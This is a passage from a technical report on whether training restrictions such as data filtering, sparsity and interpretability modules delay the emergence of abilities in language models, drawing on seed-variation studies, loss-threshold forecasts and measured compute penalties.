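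Ten seeds can show that onset varies but are too few to show how it varies. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained another 250 at each size to count, using sequences of up to 30 numbers, and tested them on sequences of 60.

At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one near zero and one high, with few runs in between. As the models grew, the share of runs in the high cluster rose mostly gradually, and so did the average score of those successful runs, but the most common score jumped once successes outnumbered failures. A minority of models below that size already had the ability, but a researcher who trains one model at each size will usually see the jump and may conclude that the ability needs a model of that size.

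Models also needed a minimum number of layers or heads to succeed. On the addition task, highly successful runs appeared suddenly once models had three layers, or two heads per layer. On the counting task, no one-layer model succeeded on the longer sequences at any width. All of them were nearly perfect on the lengths they had trained on, so their loss on text like the training data would not have revealed the failure.

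When the team widened the counting models, average accuracy fell before it rose again. Accuracy in the successful runs kept rising with width, but at first fewer runs succeeded.

Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues simulated new random seeds. They randomized the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, then trained the model further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each setting of the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

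| Share of MMLU questions in the mix | Result over 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 10% | Two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or above |
| Over 20% | All runs around or above 25%, the score for guessing |

With 10% MMLU questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around 25% or above. The smaller model's two clusters also appeared in the loss on the answers, where a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001), but not in training loss. A developer therefore could not have identified a run's cluster from its training loss alone.

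The Qwen result reflects answer format more than knowledge. A score near 0% on a four-option exam means that the model isn't naming an option, and the successful runs had mainly relearned how to answer. Randomizing two layers of a finished model is also a weaker change than retraining from scratch with a new seed.

An experiment on English grammar avoids both problems. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training questions were consistent with two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb, which is wrong in English, or moving the main clause's auxiliary. Most six-layer models scored 100% on sentences that distinguish the rules, and some scored 0%. Either kind of model would look perfect on ordinary test questions, where both rules give the same answer.

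### The delay as a change in the odds

If chance decides whether a run acquires an ability, the probability that the ability is present rises with compute, and no single amount of compute marks its onset. A restriction that delays the ability increases the compute needed to reach a given probability.

Suppose an unrestricted model has a 50% chance of gaining the ability with one unit of compute, and the odds grow with the square of compute. Suppose also that the restriction has a delay factor of 2, so a restricted model has the same chance as an unrestricted model with half the compute.

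| Compute | Chance without the restriction | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 4 | 94% | 80% |

If one unit of compute produces the ability in 50% of unrestricted models and 20% of restricted ones, a developer who trains one of each will probably learn little. Half the time, both models have the ability or both lack it. In 40% of cases only the unrestricted model has it, and in 10% only the restricted one does, which makes the restriction look helpful. The developer needs about 40 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is practical for small models but not for the largest ones.

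The restriction might also change the shape of the curve. Suppose it leaves half of all seeds unable to form the necessary circuit and has no effect on the others. The chance of success is then half the unrestricted chance at every level of compute. The delay factor is 1.6 for a developer who wants a 20% chance and 2.4 for one who wants 40%. For a developer who wants 80%, it is infinite, because a single run can never have more than a 50% chance. That developer would do better to start again with a new seed than to add compute.

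For a dangerous ability, the low end of the curve matters more. In the first example, a restricted model trained with half a unit of compute has a 6% chance of gaining the ability. If 20 developers each train such a model, there is a 71% chance that at least one of the models gains it.

### How much warning the loss gives

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether anything measured during a run predicts when that run will gain an ability. He trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in seed on an artificial language with many repeated passages, and recorded when each one learned to continue a repetition. Onset ranged from step 5,650 to 7,400.

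Among the 30 runs with identical setups, the latest onset took 1.31 times as long as the earliest. If onset times are roughly normally distributed, that range implies a standard deviation of about 7%. The difference between one restricted and one unrestricted run would then have a standard error of about 9%, so comparing a single pair could easily miss a 12% delay.

Howe compared two warning signs of onset. One was the formation of a previous-token head, the first half of the induction circuit. The other was the loss falling below 2.077 nats, the cutoff that worked best in hindsight. Both predicted the order of the 30 onsets almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.977. But the previous-token head formed a median of 975 steps before onset, about 15% of the training time, while the loss crossed its cutoff a median of 50 steps before. In at least one run, the loss crossed its cutoff only after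 the ability had appeared.

Identical models gained the ability at about the same loss, which supports a fixed loss threshold as a correlate of the ability but gives much less support to it as a cause. Repetition made up a large part of this language, so learning to continue it must have lowered the average loss a great deal. The loss probably crossed the threshold because the models were gaining the ability. An ability that affects one token in a thousand would not produce such a drop in average loss.

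Howe also trained models that could not acquire the ability. Ten were trained on the same language without repetitions, and five had only one layer. None of them learned to continue a repetition, and none set off a false alarm.

The previous-token head was a less reliable warning sign in a second language, where attending to the previous token was useful in its own right. There it formed in all ten models that could never acquire induction. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring an early improvement in the behavior itself. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the warning sign and onset, but the sign appeared at a steadier fraction of the steps to onset, about 84% over 80 runs. A forecast based on this fraction was right for all five models in a new setup.

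A developer with matched series of restricted and unrestricted models could use such a sign to check whether the restriction is blocking a known circuit. If the first half of the circuit forms only in the unrestricted models, the restriction may be blocking it even if the losses are similar. But researchers know the first half of very few circuits, and they don't know it for the circuits behind the abilities that worry safety teams most.

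Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, goes further and proposes a formula for the rate at which a circuit forms:

rate = N·ν·σ(c)·e^(−βK) − D

Here N is the number of heads still available, ν is the rate at which new combinations arise in training, and σ(c) rises with the share c of relevant training data. K is the number of parts still missing, β is a fitted penalty per part, and D is the rate at which half-built circuits break down. A circuit with only some of its parts gives no benefit, so the missing parts have to form at the same time, and the wait grows exponentially with their number. In one experiment, circuits with a total of three, four and five parts, each missing three, had completion times within a factor of 1.4 of one another.

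Dong trained a 70-million-parameter Pythia model further on plain text mixed with repeated passages. The circuit formed in none of 12 runs when these passages made up 26% of the mix or less, but in four of five runs at 28%. Larger batches didn't help when the share was too low. In another experiment, he trained the model on plain text alone before adding the repeated passages. After 3,600 steps of plain text, the model could no longer learn the ability from a mix that had worked earlier, although its validation loss had fallen smoothly throughout.

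Howe's and Dong's papers are both single-author studies of small models, and their constants should not be applied to large ones. Dong withdrew part of his evidence after finding that models had solved one test task by a shortcut. His formula was also off by 112% near the data floor. That floor must depend on the setup, because ordinary Pythia training produces induction heads without added repetition.

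### A common order of acquisition

Although timing depends heavily on chance, different models learn skills in much the same order. Liu and colleagues, who found the rank correlation of 0.81 between models in a study of 91 simple tasks, call this the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis. Models learned copying first, then string operations and extracting facts from a passage, then logic and simple world knowledge, and finally arithmetic with several steps. Training data made little difference to the order. Two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained mainly on natural language and the other with an emphasis on code, had a correlation of 0.87.

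In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models on the same text in different orders, for example by the age at which people learn its words. The models went through the same sequence of phases in every case.

Two runs can reach the same milestones in the same order but at different steps, so a stable order is compatible with random timing. But the order may be stable only for skills that clearly differ in difficulty. In the parity task of Baherwani and colleagues, where all the parts were equally hard, runs with different seeds learned the parts in different orders.

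The tests by Liu and colleagues included composite tasks, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite appeared no earlier than its components. In 19 cases it appeared before one of them, and in 3 before both. A restriction that blocks a component will therefore often hold back whatever builds on it, but some models seem to learn the composite another way. Some of the exceptions may be due to the spacing of the checkpoints, which were about 20 billion tokens apart, and the 80% accuracy requirement.

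Liu and colleagues could also predict how a model's score on a composite task would rise during training, using the score curves of tasks that the model represents similarly. On average, these predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. But the method needs prompts that the model has answered correctly, so it can't forecast an ability the model doesn't have yet. All the models in the study were ordinary transformers, and nobody has shown that a model under a safety restriction keeps the same order.

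### Blocked and spared circuits

The quanta theory lets us compare a restriction that blocks a needed circuit with one that doesn't affect it. We assume that α = 0.4, as in the artificial task of Michaud and colleagues, and that each skill is worth 1 nat on the tokens that use it. A model with 200 skills then has about 0.10 nats of reducible loss left. We also assume that an ability appears as soon as a model learns the 200th skill. The third column shows the delay estimated from the loss, which is how much more compute the restricted model used than an unrestricted model with the same loss, calculated with the refitted Chinchilla exponent.

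| Effect of the restriction | Rise in average loss (nats) | Delay factor predicted from loss | Actual delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks only the 200th skill | 0.0002 | 1.01 | The ability never appears |
| Blocks only the 7th skill | 0.02 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Slows the learning of every skill equally | 0.02 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

In the first row, the penalty is too small for any realistic comparison of training runs to detect, yet the model never acquires the ability. In the second, the restriction removes something common that the ability doesn't use, so the ability isn't delayed at all, although the loss suggests a long delay. The loss implies the correct delay only when a restriction slows everything equally. The first two rows are extreme versions of the concentrated penalties described earlier, where a rise in loss falls on a few tokens.

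A restriction that rules out one mechanism may delay an ability only until another forms during training. Transformers often form several copies of a circuit, and Dong found that late in training, removing any single head from the larger models left their copying intact. A restriction blocks an ability permanently when it removes something that every version of the mechanism needs, as limiting a standard transformer to one layer does for induction.

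A developer can look for blocked circuits without training a large model, by training small models with and without the restriction on an artificial task that requires the circuit, using many seeds. If most unrestricted runs succeed and none of 20 restricted runs does, the restricted success rate at that scale is probably below 14%. Training longer and adding layers or heads, as far as the restriction allows, would then show whether the restriction delays the circuit or blocks it.

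The natural way to test a limit on hidden reasoning is to use a task with a known number of dependent steps. A limit that allows dozens of layers leaves plenty of room for a two-layer circuit such as an induction head, but it could block a circuit that needs more consecutive steps than the limit permits.

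## Restrictions whose cost in loss and in ability has been measured

The most reliable way to measure a delay is to train two matched series of models, one with the restriction and one without, until both have gained the ability. A literature search found no study that does this. In the closest study, the researchers filtered the training data. Other researchers changed the architecture to make it easier to work out how a model reaches its outputs.

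### Filtering medical text

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* comes closest to a direct test. The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with and without medical text, and tested the largest ones on two medical exams. The unfiltered model beat chance, while the filtered ones scored close to chance. Smaller models could not be used for this comparison because they scored too low even without filtering. It therefore seems that the ability emerged somewhere below 1.8 billion parameters in the unfiltered series and had not yet emerged at that size in the filtered series.

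The filtered models scored at chance on the medical exams, as their loss would also predict. Removing whole documents raised the largest model's loss on medical text to that of an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute, which would have about 330 million parameters. Unfiltered models of that size were still too weak for the exams. This is only weak support for a loss threshold, because any long delay would have left the filtered models at chance.

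Filtering individual tokens had the larger effect on loss and also reduced ability more. Models with token filtering scored lower on one of the exams and gave far fewer correct answers to ordinary health questions, with one model answering that bullying and social media contribute to botulism.

To complete the test, someone would have to train larger filtered models until they beat chance too. If unfiltered models start to beat chance near 1.8 billion parameters, reaching that point takes about 4·10^20 FLOP. The compute ratio rises with scale, so a series with document filtering would need more than 30 times as much, or over 10^22 FLOP, which a large company could supply. With token removal, the ratio is over 7,000 and the series would need at least 2.7·10^24 FLOP, about as much as was used to train PaLM.

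### A sparse bottleneck in every layer

Neural networks seem to represent many more concepts than they have dimensions, which makes their activations hard to read. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, put a bottleneck before every feed-forward layer. The bottleneck lets through only a few of a very large number of possible features, so researchers can list what the layer received.

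The restricted models had about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 20 billion tokens each. Ordinary models of the same sizes reached about the same loss after 2.13 and 3.0 billion tokens, so the restricted ones used 9.4 and 6.7 times as many. The bottleneck also slows each training step, so training the restricted models took about 8 times as long overall at the larger size and 14 to 19 times as long at the smaller one.

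These models can be used to check whether equal loss means equal ability. The large ordinary model had a loss of 2.828 and scored 37.0% on HellaSwag and 29.3% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word from its wider context. The small ordinary model had a loss of 3.135 and scored 34.6% and 22.9%. Between the two, each 0.1-nat drop in loss corresponds to a gain of about 0.8 points on HellaSwag and 2.1 on LAMBADA. The predictions in the table use these rates to estimate how each restricted model's scores should differ from those of the ordinary model of the same size.

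| Restricted model | Loss | Difference in loss | HellaSwag, predicted | HellaSwag, actual | LAMBADA, predicted | LAMBADA, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2.808 | −0.020 | +0.2 | +1.5 | +0.4 | +1.8 |
| Large, extra training objectives | 2.842 | +0.014 | −0.1 | +0.6 | −0.3 | −2.9 |
| Small, two levels of features | 3.158 | +0.023 | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Small, three levels of features | 3.133 | −0.002 | 0.0 | +1.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 |

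All four restricted models did slightly better on HellaSwag than their loss predicts. The bottleneck may explain little of this, since these models were trained on seven to nine times as much text as the ordinary ones.

The LAMBADA results are less consistent. Two of the four models score lower than the ordinary ones, although Mack and colleagues write that their models match or beat the ordinary ones on every measure. The largest shortfall is 2.9 points, which a loss increase of 0.14 nats would cause, but the measured difference in loss is only a tenth of that. The extra objectives, added to make features easier to interpret, seem to have damaged this ability without raising the average loss much. The test has about 5,000 passages, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the shortfall, though another seed might give a different result.

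We can also estimate the loss penalty at equal training tokens. According to the refitted Chinchilla law, training the ordinary models on all 20 billion tokens would have lowered their loss by another 0.45 nats (small) and 0.36 nats (large). This gives a penalty of about 0.47 nats for the small two-level model and 0.34 for the large one. If the penalty were 0.47 nats at both sizes, the delay formula for a fixed model size would predict a tenfold increase in tokens for both. The measured increase at the larger size was only 6.7-fold, so the penalty seems to shrink as models grow. These figures are rough because the law was fitted to runs on different training data and there are only two model sizes.

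The large ordinary model is also an inefficient baseline, with just 2.3 training tokens per parameter. By the same law, a model a quarter of its size could reach the same loss with about 40% less compute. The restricted model used about 11 times as much compute as that smaller model would, although the restricted model might also do better at another size.

### A module of named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs describe a milder restriction in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). They inserted a module just before the layer that predicts tokens. The module splits the model's internal state into about 33,000 concepts with human-readable names, a larger set of unnamed concepts, and a remainder. This lets researchers see how much each concept contributed to a prediction.

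Madsen and colleagues trained matched series of models with and without the module across three orders of magnitude of compute. One pair predicts the next token, and the other consists of diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens. They conclude that interpretability adds a small offset that does not grow with compute. The exponent in the table describes how total loss changes with compute, so it is not comparable to γ.

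| Series | Exponent of total loss | Irreducible loss | 90% interval for irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 1.86 | 1.52 to 1.93 |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 | 0.49 to 1.59 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 | 1.95 to 2.84 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 | 0.14 to 2.47 |

Madsen and colleagues attribute the restricted models' steeper curves to the size of the concept module. The module has a fixed list of concepts, so it takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% at 8 billion. The smallest restricted models are therefore unusually bad, and the series appears to improve faster as the module's share shrinks. This explanation is better than taking the curves literally, which would mean that the restricted models eventually have much lower loss than the unrestricted ones. That is implausible, because a concept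 module doesn't make text more predictable.

Small experiments would overstate how much this restriction raises loss. But the fits can't show whether a small constant penalty, such as 0.02 nats, remains in large models, because the intervals in the table are much wider than that.

The team also used the small diffusion models to forecast the loss of Steerling-8B, a restricted model with 8 billion parameters. The forecast was 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. With the refitted Chinchilla exponent, an error of 0.11 nats at this point corresponds to a factor of about 2.4 in compute. Steerling-8B trained on a different mix of data, which may account for some of the gap.

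There is no otherwise identical model without the module, so we can't tell how much the module lowers Steerling-8B's test scores. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Differences in data and training could easily hide the module's effect. For example, a final stage of training with more math and code raised Steerling-8B's GSM8K score from 14.0% to 44.4%.

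In the second half of Steerling-8B's main training run, the MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak while validation loss stayed roughly flat. The team traced the decline to a schedule that masked more and more of the text. In short follow-up runs, the model scored 41.6% on MMLU with evenly spread masking levels but only 28.0%, close to chance, with heavy masking. On GSM8K, it scored slightly higher with heavy masking (35.5%) than with evenly spread levels (32.8%).

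### Networks with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried a much harsher restriction. They trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has few connections, so researchers can trace how the model does a simple task, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The parts of the network needed for such tasks were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss.

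Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of comparable capability. If we treat this as a fixed waste of training compute, the refitted Chinchilla exponent implies that a sparse model has 2.3 to 3.4 times the reducible loss of an ordinary one at equal compute. With effective compute growing 30-fold a year, a developer would need 16 to 24 months to make up the difference.

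Sparse models are inefficient partly because graphics chips are fastest at multiplying large blocks of numbers, and the training method Gao and colleagues used still handled zeros as if they were ordinary weights. Better software could reduce this waste, but they doubt that sparse models will ever be as efficient as ordinary ones.

They define capability as pretraining loss, so their estimate can't show whether sparse models gain abilities at the same loss as ordinary ones, but they do offer one piece of indirect evidence. The tokens that were hard for a sparse model were mostly also hard for an ordinary one, and the two models' losses on individual tokens were about as strongly correlated as those of two ordinary models with different seeds. The loss penalty from sparsity therefore doesn't seem to fall mainly on particular kinds of text, at least in code. A few important tokens could still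 be exceptions, since they would barely affect the correlation.

Milder sparsity can raise loss much less. *The Journey Matters* (2025) covers models pruned gradually during pretraining. Their loss follows the scaling law for ordinary models, with the average parameter count over the run in place of model size. A model pruned from 1 billion parameters to 400 million, with an average of 700 million, should thus reach about the same loss as an ordinary 700-million-parameter model. It also uses about the same training compute, so it has almost no loss penalty at equal compute.

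Restricting attention might affect abilities differently. In *Prototype Transformer*, Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) replace attention with channels built around learned vectors, some of which come to represent nameable concepts. They report that the design scales well compared with their baselines and performs well on a set of language-understanding tests. But induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, are attention heads, so a model without attention would have to learn to do this another way.

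### Changes to finished models

Changing a finished model can damage an ability the model has already learned, but it can't delay the ability's first appearance. The medical filtering study compared filtering with unlearning, which alters a finished model to suppress what it knows about a subject. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on medical text until they matched an unfiltered model's medical loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing filtering by token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning, even though unlearning had raised the loss more at first. The initial rise in loss was a poor guide to how hard the knowledge was to restore.

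Researchers had already expressed rises in loss as lost compute for trained models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features that people can try to interpret. Researchers can test it by putting the rewritten activations back into the model and measuring how much the loss rises. Earlier studies had compared this rise with the rise from setting the activations to zero, which is so large that even a poor autoencoder looks good.

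OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) instead measures the loss penalty by how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. With a 16-million-feature autoencoder inserted, GPT-4 had the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the refitted Chinchilla law predicts that a tenfold cut in compute would raise loss by only about 0.05 nats.

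A tenfold loss of compute isn't a delay factor of 10, even though it sounds much worse than 0.05 nats. Removing the autoencoder from GPT-4 restores the original model immediately. The comparison also covers only loss, so GPT-4 with the autoencoder may not have the same abilities as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

Quantization saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits. Going from four bits to two reduces the number of values a weight can take from 16 to four. *Do Emergent Abilities Exist in Quantized Large Language Models* (2023) covers learning from examples in the prompt, chain-of-thought reasoning and following instructions. All three abilities survived at 4 bits, but performance dropped severely at 2 bits. Berti and colleagues describe many of the 2-bit scores as close to random, and add that a little fine-tuning afterwards can restore much of the performance.

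In *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models* (2024), quantization generally hurt multi-step math and self-calibration (how well a model judges its own answers) more than learning from examples or following instructions, especially in small models. In models with at least 13 billion parameters, quantizing the weights to 4 bits reduced performance by no more than 2% on all the abilities tested.

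A quantized model has a single pretraining loss, so its loss alone can't explain why its math suffers more than its ability to follow instructions. The difference could still fit a threshold theory if math requires a lower loss than following instructions does. It could also arise because small errors accumulate over the steps of a long solution. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing the quantized model with an unquantized one that was trained less and so has the same loss. If the quantized model is worse at math, rounding has harmed its math in a way that the loss doesn't measure.

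Berti and colleagues suggest that training in low precision from the start might reduce the damage. This restriction on training could delay an ability, but results from rounding the weights of finished models are a poor guide to how long the delay would be, because a model trained with coarse weights can adapt to them.
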